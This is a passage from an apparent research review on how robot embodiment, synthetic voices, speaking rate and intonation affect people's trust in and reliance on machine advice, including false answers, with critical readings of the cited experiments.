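The two talking advisers changed people's minds slightly more often than the text box did. The human-shaped one had no measurable advantage over the talking machine, which did one point better, a difference well within what chance would produce.

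Even the small advantage of responsive speech is somewhat uncertain. It was weaker when people decided whether to fire, where it was borderline for the humanoid and not statistically reliable for the talking machine. The experiment also can't separate the effect of hearing a voice from the effect of getting a response. The talking advisers said things like "I don't agree" and "Thank you for changing your mind", which puts some social pressure on a person in the next round. A text box displaying the same remarks might have worked just as well.

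Shape may have had so little effect partly because people rated the humanoid as barely more humanlike than a talking box. Once the machine spoke and reacted, a face and arms changed their impression very little, at least on a computer screen. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how people would respond if they saw one adviser as much more human than another.

The 65.1 percent for the text box is probably the more striking figure, because it shows that most of the effect was there without a body, a face or a voice during the task. Participants rated the adviser's ability to do the job at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, those who thought the robot more intelligent also switched more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that people deferred to its competence and not merely to its authority. That is plausible, but people gave these ratings after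 the task and, as in the mock fire, may have inferred them from what they had just done.

### A coach that wouldn't let people stop

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) studied whether a robot could keep people at a dull, difficult job after they had asked to stop. Such influence takes longer than advice on a photograph, which is over in seconds.

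Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach named Alex commented on each attempt. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready, though there was no test. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to continue, ending with the claim that continuing was "absolutely essential". The researchers adapted these lines from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter urged people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. The researchers measured how long people kept practising between their first request to stop and their fifth.

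The first study had 60 participants. Each had one of three coaches: a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a modified Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The coach was either in the room or on live video. People practised for an extra 936 seconds on average with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with one on video. This difference of about four minutes fell just short of statistical significance, but was narrowly significant once the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop. The coach's presence had no reliable effect on another measure, the number of extra images people examined. The averages also include people coached by the woman, so they don't show the effect of robots alone.

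The difference between humans and robots was much larger. People gave the human coach nearly 22 extra minutes and each of the robots a little under ten. A second study, with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, added a robot called Baxter that stood about six feet tall, in case the other two had seemed too small and cute to obey. The larger robot did not get the cadets to practise more. They practised for nearly 28 extra minutes for a human, about eight for Baxter, and slightly longer than that for Nao and the Roomba.

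All the robots used the same synthetic voice and script, which may be why the humanoid did no better than the vacuum cleaner. The human coach followed the script too, but she had both a human voice and a human body, and it is unclear from these studies which of the two accounts for the extra time participants gave her. The first study also excluded seven people who didn't finish within the hour. Some of them may have been the most obedient participants, which would make the reported averages too low.

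Most people still did what the robots asked, and they worked as carefully as those with a human coach. They may not have been wrong to comply. The researchers had invented the on-screen scores, which showed participants as already good enough to pass. But in earlier work, people needed several hundred attempts to master the task, and these participants first asked to stop after about 23. "Keep practising" was therefore reasonable advice, even though the coach would have given it to anyone. The results show compliance, but not that people will obey a robot when obeying harms them.

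### Moving the voice out of the body

Leila Takayama, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass ran an experiment that separated a robot's voice from its body. Forty people worked with a robot on a desert survival exercise, which involves judging what would be most useful to someone stranded there. The robot always agreed with some participants and sometimes disagreed with others. Its voice came either from its own body or from a separate control box.

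People liked the disagreeing robot better when its voice came from the box, and the agreeing robot better when its voice came from its body. The researchers had expected that distance might soften a disagreement, much as polite phrasing does. Participants changed their answers more often when the robot disagreed, but moving the voice affected their feelings about the robot instead. The experiment was also small, with about ten people in each combination of conditions.

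The result suggests that a body does not always add influence. Much of the most important safety advice involves disagreeing with people, such as telling them not to take a second dose or not to make a turn. A body may make such advice less welcome, and people will not necessarily obey a design more because they like it better.

### Why the results differ

The kind of request probably explains some of the variation. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between going along with other people to win their approval and going along because their opinion is evidence about the facts. A robot in the room is harder to refuse politely, so its presence should matter most when people already know what they think and only have to decide whether to oblige, as when a robot asks them to throw away books. Presence should matter less when people need a robot's help to read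 an aerial photograph, because being in the room is not evidence that the robot can read it well.

This explanation fits Bainbridge's result and the lack of an effect in the drone experiment, but it fits other evidence less well. The coach relied almost entirely on social pressure, yet its physical presence had only a weak effect. The drone robot also applied some pressure by commenting on people's choices, and this worked no better in person. The puzzle tutor, whose advice was useful information, did benefit from being in the room. People may just pay more attention to a machine sitting next to them.

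Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people's compliance depends on how well an adviser seems to suit its task. A box with cameras already looks capable of classifying photographs, so arms and a face would not make people comply more. A robot with expressive eyes and gestures might seem better qualified to judge a stranger's intentions or negotiate, and people might follow it more on those tasks. Goetz and colleagues had earlier found some support for this idea: people complied more with a robot whose manner matched the seriousness of the task. But that experiment tested demeanour rather than bodies, and the drone experiments used only one kind of task.

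A robot's assigned role may matter more than its shape, but these findings also conflict. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority. In a third, people who worked with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever was in charge.

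Ceiling effects are another possible explanation. If nearly everyone already follows an adviser, a body can't raise the figure much, and 95 percent of people followed the robots in the office evacuations. But a ceiling effect can't fully explain the drone experiment, where people rejected the robot's opinion in about two out of five disagreements. In the second experiment, compliance didn't fall sharply when the researchers removed the human shape and most of the speech. All three advisers were introduced as a partner that could process the images, and that description may have persuaded people before the adviser's appearance could influence them.

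## Does a human-sounding voice win more reliance than text or a mechanical voice?

In the drone experiments, advisers that talked changed people's minds only slightly more often than one that typed its opinions. The talking advisers also reacted to people's choices, so it is unclear how much the voice contributed. Other experiments kept the words the same and changed only whether people read or heard them, or which voice spoke them. Some measured what people did with the advice, but others measured only their opinions of it.

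### False answers, heard and read

The most direct evidence on wrong answers comes from Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), who ran two online experiments in Germany with about 400 people each. Half read answers from a search engine, and the other half heard a smart speaker read out the same text. Each person got six answers, three of which contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated, from one to seven, how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer.

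| Experiment | Answer | Credibility when read | Credibility when heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Accurate | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| First | False | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second | Accurate | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Second | False | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In the first experiment, speech raised the ratings of false answers but not of accurate ones. Readers rated false answers 0.63 points below accurate ones, while listeners rated them only 0.31 points below. In the second experiment, the gaps were 0.60 for readers and 0.38 for listeners. So speech made answers more believable on average and made people worse at telling true answers from false ones.

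The effect is modest, and people who read the false answers found them fairly credible too. The second experiment reused the answers from the first, so the finding rests on only three pieces of false information. Some participants may also have been judging smart speakers and search engines in general. The experiments measured belief rather than reliance, since nobody had to act on an answer.

Gaiser later wrote a dissertation on the subject. She found that people like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question what they hear, according to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from IWM, the German research institute where she did the work.

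Some comparisons find no advantage for speech. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 experiment by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues on WhatsApp messages, in which people found videos more credible than text but audio no more so. Some older studies of online news found that people preferred the written version.

### Adding a voice to text

Many chatbots now read their answers aloud while showing them as text. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested this with 2,165 American adults, who asked a simulated chatbot 20 ready-made questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers as text, and about half also heard them in a synthetic voice.

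People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The increase was larger than average for general health questions and smaller for questions about medications and careers. But the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere.

The voice therefore seems to have changed how likely people thought a wrong answer was, but not how much harm they thought it would do. The researchers did not vary whether the answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the voice made people's estimates more or less accurate.

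Tessitore and colleagues found even less difference between using ChatGPT by voice and by text for story-based tasks. The abstract reports a difference on only one of nine questions about trust and usefulness: people who had used speech scored higher on general trust in technology (p = 0.019). If speech had no effect and the nine questions were independent, there would still be about a 16 percent chance of a result this strong on at least one of them. People who used speech did not find ChatGPT more truthful than text users did, and they had just as many doubts about its accuracy.

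### Hints that never helped

*Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021) measured people's behavior by giving 163 participants an online quiz of 20 general-knowledge questions, each with at least two plausible answers. After a participant chose an answer, an assistant commented on it, and the participant answered again. The assistant suggested a different answer, gave selective facts or asked whether the participant was sure. It never confirmed the first answer or hinted at the correct one.

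People received the assistant's comments as text, in the robotic voice built into Apple's computers, or in an actor's recorded voice. They changed their answers 19 percent of the time with text, 23 percent with the robotic voice and 30 percent with the human voice. In a 20-question quiz, that is about four, five and six changes.

Only the difference between text and the human voice was statistically reliable. The robotic voice fell in between, and with about 54 people in each group, the experiment could not establish whether it differed from either. We therefore can't tell whether people responded to hearing any voice or specifically to hearing a human one. The actor also added an occasional "oh" or "uhm", which may have had a separate effect. However, Schreuter and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Lee in which people playing a trivia game conformed more to a human-sounding voice than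 to a robotic one.

The result comes close to measuring overreliance, because the hints were designed to be useless. But the researchers counted every changed answer, including any that improved. People also sometimes change their minds when they see a question twice, and no group answered twice without hints, so the 19 percent for text may include many changes unrelated to the assistant. The 11-point difference between text and the human voice is more informative, because both groups had the same chance to reconsider.

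### Why speech might persuade more than text

One common explanation is that a voice makes a machine seem more human, and people believe humans more readily. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike, and those who found it more humanlike also found it more trustworthy. But this is only a correlation, and people may instead attribute human qualities to a system because they already trust it.

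An experiment with handwriting casts doubt on the idea that people follow spoken advice because its source seems more human. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) had 724 people choose among three products, one of which was recommended. People followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones, even though they thought the handwritten ones came from a more humanlike source.

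The Stanford group later ran five online experiments with 6,103 people. Participants were again more likely to follow spoken recommendations than written ones, whether a person or a machine spoke, and this held for choices with real consequences. The researchers attributed part of the effect to urgency, because spoken words are gone as soon as the speaker finishes, which seems to make listeners want to decide. However, the experiments tested recommendations, not factual errors, so they are evidence about persuasion in general.

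Memory may also play a part. *Not-so Easy Listening*, a study of shopping by voice, found that people have more trouble comparing options they hear than options they see, because they have to keep them all in mind. As a result, they choose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often, which suggests they find the decision hard and are not simply trusting the adviser. This difficulty should matter less when a smart speaker gives a single answer, because there is nothing to compare. Gaiser and Utz also note that in some research on teaching, students needed less mental effort when they heard material than when they read it.

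Utz points out that readers can go back over a text and find inconsistencies, while listeners usually can't. This would explain why listeners were more lenient toward false answers in her experiments with Gaiser, but they did not test this explanation, for example by giving some people text that disappeared. It can't explain the higher accuracy ratings in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, where the text stayed on the screen.

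Gaiser and Utz tested whether missing sources matter by crediting some answers to a reputable source, some to a poor one and some to nobody. In their first experiment, readers rated an answer with no source about as low in credibility as one from a poor source (5.37 and 5.30), while listeners found it as credible as one from a reputable source (5.79 and 5.80). In the second experiment, neither group found an answer less credible for lacking a source, and the difference between listeners and readers was no longer reliable. It is therefore uncertain whether a missing source matters less to listeners than to readers. But listeners evidently don't find a smart speaker's answers less credible when it names no source, so its maker has little reason to include one.

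### A robot that plays Battleship

Synthetic voices now often sound human, so designers choose between a natural voice and a deliberately mechanical one. In *Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*, Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice affects how people respond to bad advice. Sixty people first helped select the most suitable natural and mechanical voices. Then 68 people played Battleship, a game of finding hidden ships on a grid, with a robot assistant that used one of those voices.

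People were more likely to rely on the robot when it had the natural voice, even though it repeatedly gave incorrect advice. They also perceived it as safer with that voice. But the researchers found no direct effect on trust, and they conclude that natural voices "might not lead to over-reliance".

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result, because overreliance means following wrong advice. A possible defence is that the natural voice was easier to understand. People may ignore a mechanical voice's advice simply because they mishear it, in which case a clearer voice would increase reliance on both good and bad advice. The natural voice was also low-pitched, while the mechanical one had a neutral pitch, so naturalness alone may not explain the effect.

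Players may also have had good reason to follow a robot they considered unreliable. In standard Battleship, ships cover 17 of the 100 squares, so a random opening shot misses 83 percent of the time. A robot that was wrong three times out of four would still beat guessing. Whether the players overtrusted this robot depends on how often it was right and whether they had a better way to choose.

The experiment's measures add to the difficulty because Becker and colleagues use acceptance of advice to measure trust and response time to measure compliance, whereas acceptance is more usually a measure of reliance. More importantly, the natural voice made people more likely to act on advice from a robot that kept making mistakes.

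### A robot lost in a maze

*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025) reports that people followed a robot more when it had a better voice, but said in questionnaires that they trusted it less. The detailed figures don't support either result very well. If both hold, a designer using a survey would draw the wrong conclusion about which voice people rely on.

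Sixty people guided a humanoid robot called Pepper through a small maze to find a "treasure". They sat in the next room and watched a video call that showed only what was in front of the robot. At each junction, Pepper listed the possible directions and recommended one, and the participant chose with a keyboard. Those who got the robot back before its battery ran out earned an extra shopping voucher.

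Half of the participants heard Pepper's built-in voice, which is metallic and childlike, with an average pitch of 333 hertz. The others heard a newer synthetic voice that sounded like an adult woman, at 226 hertz. The researchers matched the voices for speed and duration and showed participants subtitles. These steps made differences in intelligibility matter less, but the voices still differed in apparent age and pitch as well as naturalness.

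The robot recommended a dead end at the first junction and at up to two others. When it reached one, it admitted that they had gone the wrong way and then tried to repair the participant's trust in one of three ways:

- It justified the mistake by saying that its sensors must have been wrong, perhaps because of all the walls.
- It promised to do better next time.
- It denied responsibility, insisting that its sensor readings had been correct.

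The team picked these lines after asking 50 people online what Pepper could do to regain their trust. An apology did not make the top three.

The researchers' counts of how often people accepted recommendations, good and bad together, are as follows:

| Robot's response to mistakes | Built-in voice | Newer voice |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 145 of 180 (81%) | 141 of 157 (90%) |
| Justification | 147 of 167 (88%) | 161 of 185 (87%) |
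| Promise | 158 of 181 (87%) | 146 of 184 (79%) |
| All three | 450 of 528 (85%) | 448 of 526 (85%) |

Overall, people followed the two voices equally often. The reported advantage for the newer voice probably comes from how the statistical model works. When a model allows the effect of the voice to depend on what the robot says, the figure it gives for "voice" may describe just one of the three responses. The paper's figure is 0.76, and the raw counts for denial alone give almost exactly that:

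$$\ln\frac{141}{16} - \ln\frac{145}{35} \approx 0.75$$

The newer voice seems to have done better when the robot denied its mistake and worse when it promised to improve. But only ten people heard each combination of voice and response, so one or two stubborn participants could have produced much of either difference.

The questionnaires showed no overall difference between the voices in how capable or moral people found the robot. The built-in voice got higher ratings only when the robot justified its mistakes.

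The evidence that the repairs worked is also weak. Fifty-three of the 60 participants said the robot had regained their trust, and people followed it about as often after its second mistake as before. But everyone who reached a dead end heard one of the three responses, so we can't tell what people would have done if the robot had said nothing. The robot was also right at most junctions, and participants risked only the loss of a voucher, so they had good reason to keep following it whatever it said.

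### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Other research better supports the idea that people's opinions of a voice don't predict what they do. In the doctoral thesis *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, which includes five experiments on accent, naturalness and other qualities of voices, Torre argues that explicit ratings do not predict trusting behaviour. Becker and colleagues found more reliance without more trust. In the drone experiment, people rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent but did not follow it more.

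Ratings can differ from decisions partly because a rating is usually an overall impression formed after the task, while a decision also depends on the alternatives. In the online maze experiments, for example, many people chose a robot they no longer trusted because they thought a bad guide was better than none. Ratings can also differ from each other, as in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, where the voice made individual answers seem more accurate but did not make the system seem more trustworthy.

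Romeo and colleagues suggest that people want different voices for different purposes, perhaps a cheerful one for company and a serious one for risky decisions. They cite an experiment set after an imaginary crash on the moon, in which people trusted smiling on-screen navigators less than serious ones. The idea is plausible, but the maze results are too uncertain to support it much. In small experiments, ratings and behaviour can also appear to conflict by chance, because both measures are noisy.

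### A voice and a bad record

Speech can help a robot keep people's trust when it performs badly. In two online experiments, Amandus Krantz and colleagues (2022) showed 227 people videos of a humanoid robot that worked properly or behaved faultily, and that either spoke or stayed silent. The faults lowered people's trust in the silent robot, but this loss almost entirely disappeared when the robot spoke. People also rated the talking robot as more intelligent, which the researchers think may explain the effect.

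This result is worrying because a robot's ability to speak is no evidence that its other functions work. But the participants only watched videos and answered questions. They had nothing to lose if the robot failed, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed its advice.

Ilaria Torre and colleagues (2018) found that behaviour can outweigh a good first impression. In their investment game, participants decided over several rounds how much money to give a partner. The money grew, and the partner then decided how much to give back. The amounts participants invested showed how far they trusted the partner, which was a computer that spoke with either a standard southern English accent or an accent from Liverpool or Birmingham. According to *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people invested more with the standard accent, but only when the computer gave generous returns.

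The voice therefore affected how people responded to the partner's conduct, but did not protect a partner that treated them badly. Participants in this game learned after every round how much they had got back, whereas the people who heard false answers from a smart speaker, or useless hints in a quiz, got no such feedback during the task. A voice may have more lasting influence when mistakes stay hidden, as they often do when someone asks an assistant a factual question and moves on. The investment game also tests whether people expect a partner to be fair, not whether they expect its advice to be correct.

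### Which qualities of a voice matter

A voice that sounds more human usually differs in other ways too, and some of those may matter more. In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) studied whether synthetic voices could serve as a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. They found that a voice's influence on decisions depended on how engaging it was, how easy it was to understand and how well it suited the subject. These qualities are distinct from sounding human, and a clear mechanical voice might do well on at least two of them.

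Other research suggests that qualities besides human-likeness matter. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a small study of 36 people, found that features of synthetic female voices in Mandarin shifted people's choices. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports that the voice people find most human is not necessarily the one they prefer to talk to.

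Schreuter and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Baird and colleagues in which people liked voices more as they sounded more human. The experiment found no dip in liking for nearly human voices, as the "uncanny valley" theory would predict. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but recoil when the resemblance is close and still imperfect. Discomfort with nearly human voices is therefore not a dependable safeguard against overtrust.

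Similarity to the listener may also matter. *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, a news release from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, describes an experiment in which 401 people completed a personality survey and said whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Snyder, one of the researchers, voice assistants with personalities similar to the participants' led unvaccinated people to consider vaccination. The reported change was in intention, and the similarity was in personality, not in how the voice sounded. But Snyder notes that future assistants could adapt to a user's cadence and accent, and warns that similarity could also have harmful uses.

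The speech researcher Roger Moore argued in 2017 that machines should have clear but recognisably robotic voices, so that people don't overestimate what the machines can do. The Battleship experiment gives this proposal some support. But in the Stanford experiments, people followed spoken recommendations more than written ones even when the voice was automated, so advice in a robotic voice might still persuade people more than the same advice in writing.

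## How do speaking rate and pitch change belief and compliance?

Researchers base many of their predictions about synthetic voices on experiments with human speakers, which go back to the 1970s. Those experiments give fairly good evidence that speed and intonation change how confident a speaker sounds, but there is much less evidence that they change what listeners do.

### Fast and slow human speakers

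In 1976 Norman Miller and colleagues played people a recorded message about the dangers of drinking coffee, at either 102 or 195 words a minute. The fast version persuaded listeners more, and they found its speaker more credible. But 102 words a minute is far slower than ordinary conversation, so the slow recording may have sounded odd enough to put people off.

William Apple, Lynn Streeter and Robert Krauss tested the effects of speed and pitch separately in 1979 by altering recordings of men answering interview questions. They raised or lowered the pitch by 20 percent and made the speech 30 percent faster or slower. Listeners judged the men less truthful and more nervous when their voices were higher, and less truthful and less persuasive when they spoke slowly. The study measured only these opinions, and listeners did not have to act on what the men said.

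Telephone surveys provide some evidence on compliance. José Benkí and colleagues analysed 1,380 calls in which 100 interviewers asked people to take part in a survey, according to PsyBlog's *The Best Way To Change People’s Minds*. Interviewers who spoke at about 3.5 words a second, or 210 a minute, succeeded much more often than those who spoke very fast or very slowly. Varying their pitch made no difference, the journalist Christie Nicholson notes. The interviewers chose their own speeds, though, so good interviewers may simply tend to speak at a comfortable pace.

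*How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) reports four experiments in which speakers who tried to persuade listeners with their voices succeeded. The speakers raised their pitch, varied it more and talked faster, but none of that changed anyone's attitude, according to the passages that Temple Law quotes from the paper. They persuaded listeners by speaking louder and varying their loudness, which made them seem more confident. A designer who copied people trying to sound persuasive would therefore also copy several things that don't help.

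### Sounding confident

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a speaker's voice changes what listeners believe. One is that listeners treat the voice as evidence of how sure the speaker is. The other is that the voice affects how well listeners can think about the message, most obviously when the speech is too fast.

Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019), in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, tested the first explanation in an experiment with 394 people. They varied whether a speaker talked fast or slowly, whether the intonation fell or rose, and whether listeners were likely to think hard about the message. Both speed and intonation affected how confident the speaker seemed.

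Confidence then changed attitudes in two ways. Listeners who weren't thinking hard used it as a shortcut and agreed more with a speaker who sounded sure. *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* reports that among listeners who were thinking hard, the speaker's confidence influenced their thoughts about the message, which then affected their attitudes. So telling people to listen carefully would not necessarily protect them from a confident voice.

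Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you may not protect you much from the influence of their voice. In one of Van Zant and Berger's experiments, speakers' voices influenced even listeners who said they knew the speakers' aim, according to Scientific American.

*Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports three further experiments on listeners who were giving a message a moderate amount of thought. Falling intonation helped persuade them only under certain circumstances.

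Listeners may also confuse confidence with honesty. In 2021 Louise Goupil and colleagues randomly altered the pitch, loudness and length of spoken nonsense words and asked people how certain, or how honest, the speaker sounded. Much the same pattern of falling pitch at the end, a louder start and faster speech made speakers sound both certain and honest. It held for listeners with different native languages. An honest speaker whose voice accurately conveys her doubt may therefore sound less truthful.

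A person's confident tone is often some evidence that they are right, because many speakers sound surer when they know the answer. But a text-to-speech program can give a false sentence exactly the same confident, falling intonation as a true one. Listeners can't use its tone to judge whether an answer is right unless the designers have connected the voice to some measure of how likely the answer is to be correct.

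### Less time to think

The second explanation matters more for bad advice because it concerns whether listeners can tell good reasons from poor ones. Smith and Shaffer (1995) played people strong or weak arguments at 180 or 220 words a minute. A 600-word message would end about 36 seconds sooner at the faster speed.

Listeners who heard the fast version distinguished less between strong and weak arguments, whether the topic was highly or only moderately relevant to them. But fast speech increased agreement only when the topic was moderately relevant, apparently because listeners found the speaker more credible.

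Among people with the most at stake, fast speech narrowed the gap between agreement with good arguments and agreement with bad ones, without raising agreement overall. An experiment that measured only average agreement would have missed this effect. A weak argument isn't the same as a false answer, but this is the kind of harm described earlier, in which a voice narrows the gap between how often people accept good and bad advice.

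Speech can also be too slow to hold people's attention. *Vocal speed and processing of persuasive messages*, which covers six studies with 3,958 people, reports that faster speech makes listeners process a message more, but only up to a point. *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, tested four speeds from extremely slow to extremely fast and found that perceived confidence didn't rise in a straight line with speed either.

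These curves may explain why older experiments disagree. An experiment that compares slow with moderate speech could find that speed helps, while one that compares moderate with very fast speech could find the opposite. Labels such as "fast" also make the results harder to compare, since the telephone interviewers' best speed was 210 words a minute, only 10 below the speed that Smith and Shaffer called fast. *Talking fast and changing attitudes*, a critique with a new, more tightly controlled experiment, did not support the simple theory that fast talkers persuade people by seeming more credible.

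### How fast should an assistant talk?

Penn State's *Moderate voice speed and conversation-like interactions* describes three experiments in which Brett Christenson and colleagues tested digital assistants that spoke at slow, moderate or fast speeds. In the first, an assistant helped 753 people draw up a personal budget. Those who heard the moderate voice said they were more likely to use the assistant than those who heard the slow or fast one.

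In the second experiment, 266 people made a health plan with an assistant that either recited a script or held a conversation. With the script, people who heard the moderate-speed voice were about 5.5 times as likely to share their contact details as those who heard the fast voice, and about twice as likely as those who heard the slow one. These differences were smaller when the assistant held a conversation. In the third experiment, 252 people asked an Amazon Echo for a dessert recipe, and those who heard the moderate-speed voice again said they were more likely to order the ingredients.

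The article describes these outcomes as how likely people said they were to do something, which is closer to measuring attitudes than reliance. The plans and recipes also weren't deliberately wrong. If a moderate voice makes people willing to use an assistant for a health plan, whether that helps or harms them depends on whether the plan is sound.

The effect of speed may also depend on intonation. In *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026), 580 people heard an assistant speak quickly or slowly, with high or low intonation. When the assistant spoke quickly, livelier intonation increased "parasocial attraction", a one-sided liking like that felt for a television presenter. People who felt more of this attraction also trusted the assistant more, partly because it seemed more human. The study measured these responses with questionnaires. It varied the voice but not the liking, so it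 is better evidence that voice affects liking than that liking causes trust.

### Speeding up a single word

A much smaller change in speed might influence a decision if it falls on the right word. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (2025), using an imaginary fitness app that asked for permission to collect personal data. The request ended with a synthetic female voice saying "Please choose Decline or Accept".

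The researchers first ran listening tests to find a change that was noticeable but still sounded natural. Slowing a word down tended to make it sound less natural, so they sped one word up by 20 percent instead. They predicted that people would favour the other word because it would stand out more. A faster "Accept" should therefore have led more people to decline.

In the main experiment, 594 people each heard one request and clicked a button. The least intrusive request was for their fitness goals and gender, with a promise to delete the data afterwards. The most intrusive was for their medical history, which would be shared with companies worldwide and kept for ten years.

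| Speed of the two words | Accepted, low intrusion | Accepted, medium intrusion | Accepted, high intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| "Decline" 20% faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| "Accept" 20% faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

The researchers' planned tests showed no reliable difference at any level of intrusion. The largest gap in the table, 16 points for a faster "Accept" at medium intrusion, was in the opposite direction to their prediction.

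Leschanowsky and colleagues then combined the two altered versions and compared them with the normal one. The odds of accepting were about one and a half times as high when either word was faster (p = 0.036 in the final model). But they advise caution, and they chose to combine the groups after seeing that both leaned towards acceptance, which makes such a result much easier to get by chance.

Their explanation is that an uneven sentence disrupts the balance between the options, so people fall back on the habit of clicking "Accept". That is possible, and it would be a concern because people who heard an altered version rated the speed of the words as no more important to their decision than people who heard the unaltered one did. But what the app asked for mattered far more than the speed of the words, and for now the experiment is better evidence that designers can't easily steer people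 by speeding up one word.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 343 people, also suggests that speech does not always persuade more than text. People said they were less likely to accept a spoken request than a written one when the request was moderately intrusive. The difference was not reliable at the other two levels of intrusiveness.

### Authoritative voices and false answers in Mandarin

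The most striking figures on false information come from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, in which 36 people heard synthetic female voices in Mandarin. The researchers compared each of five voices (authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain) with a neutral one. In one task, people chose among pieces of information, and the researchers counted how often they picked a particular false one.

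| Voice | Chose the false target, neutral voice | Chose the false target, altered voice |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

If these figures are roughly right, tone of voice can more than triple the acceptance of a false claim. That effect is far larger than any in the experiments on voice and text, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The percentages for the authoritative voice match 5 and 17 choices out of 22, so each may rest on very few decisions. The paper's headline result, a 2,027.6 percent increase in choices of a product, starts from 2.9 percent, which matches one choice in 34.

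The experiment also can't show whether speed or pitch was responsible. The authoritative voice measured 238 hertz, slightly below the neutral voice's 248. The emotional voice was much higher, at 323 hertz, but worked about as well as the authoritative one. Both were slower than the neutral voice, at 4.0 sounds a second compared with 4.6, but the friendly voice was also slower and had a weaker effect. The urgent voice was supposed to be fast but was almost the same speed as the neutral one. The voices also differed in texture and expression, and participants who were asked what had influenced them mentioned intonation and timbre far more often than pitch or rhythm.

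In a second task, people heard false information and rated their trust in it from one to seven. The emotional voice raised trust only from 4.97 to 5.20, while the friendly voice lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42 and the urgent voice from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant said the friendly voice seemed too casual for the subject. So the friendly voice apparently made people more likely to choose a false claim in the first task but less likely to trust one in the second. The tasks used different material, but the mismatch is another reason not to predict people's choices from their trust ratings.

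A plausible explanation for the big difference between the tasks is that the first made people compare claims. People who must pick one of several unfamiliar claims have little basis for choosing, so an authoritative-sounding voice can determine their choice, whereas people rating a single claim don't have to choose. Voice assistants usually give one answer to a question, which is closer to the second task.

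### Sounding trustworthy

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), 180 people in the UK rated short sentences, such as "I will direct you on this," spoken by six human and six synthetic voices. The human speakers recorded each sentence twice, first in their normal voice and then while trying to sound trustworthy.

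Listeners rated the synthetic voices as more trustworthy than humans speaking normally. When the humans tried to sound trustworthy, their ratings rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale, and overall they no longer differed reliably from the synthetic voices. The researchers write in their abstract that the synthetic voices sounded less trustworthy than humans who were trying to sound trustworthy, but their detailed results show this only for the White human speakers.

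Some of the gap between the human and synthetic voices could come from recording quality. The human speakers used their own microphones at home, while the software-generated voices had no room noise.

Listeners tended to rate faster speech higher. The researchers estimated that a seven-syllable sentence spoken at five syllables a second (1.4 seconds) would score about 0.2 points higher than one spoken at four (1.75 seconds). This difference is small. It is also correlational, because the researchers measured each speaker's speed but did not alter it. The sentences also contained no advice that listeners could check or follow.

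In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), researchers recorded eight Mandarin speakers saying factual sentences in a confident or doubtful tone, and made AI copies of their voices. Forty listeners rated the human and AI voices on 16 scales. The human voices were rated more trustworthy overall. But for both kinds of voice, speech that sounded more confident also sounded more trustworthy, and this relationship was about 9 percent stronger for the AI voices.

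People therefore seem to trust a voice more when it sounds confident, even if they know or sense that it is artificial. However, the same people rated confidence and trustworthiness, so those who simply liked a voice may have rated it higher on both.

### Pitch and gender

Pitch is hard to study separately from gender because it is one of the main cues listeners use to judge whether a speaker is a man or a woman. If a designer lowers a voice from 200 hertz to 110, listeners will probably think a man is speaking.

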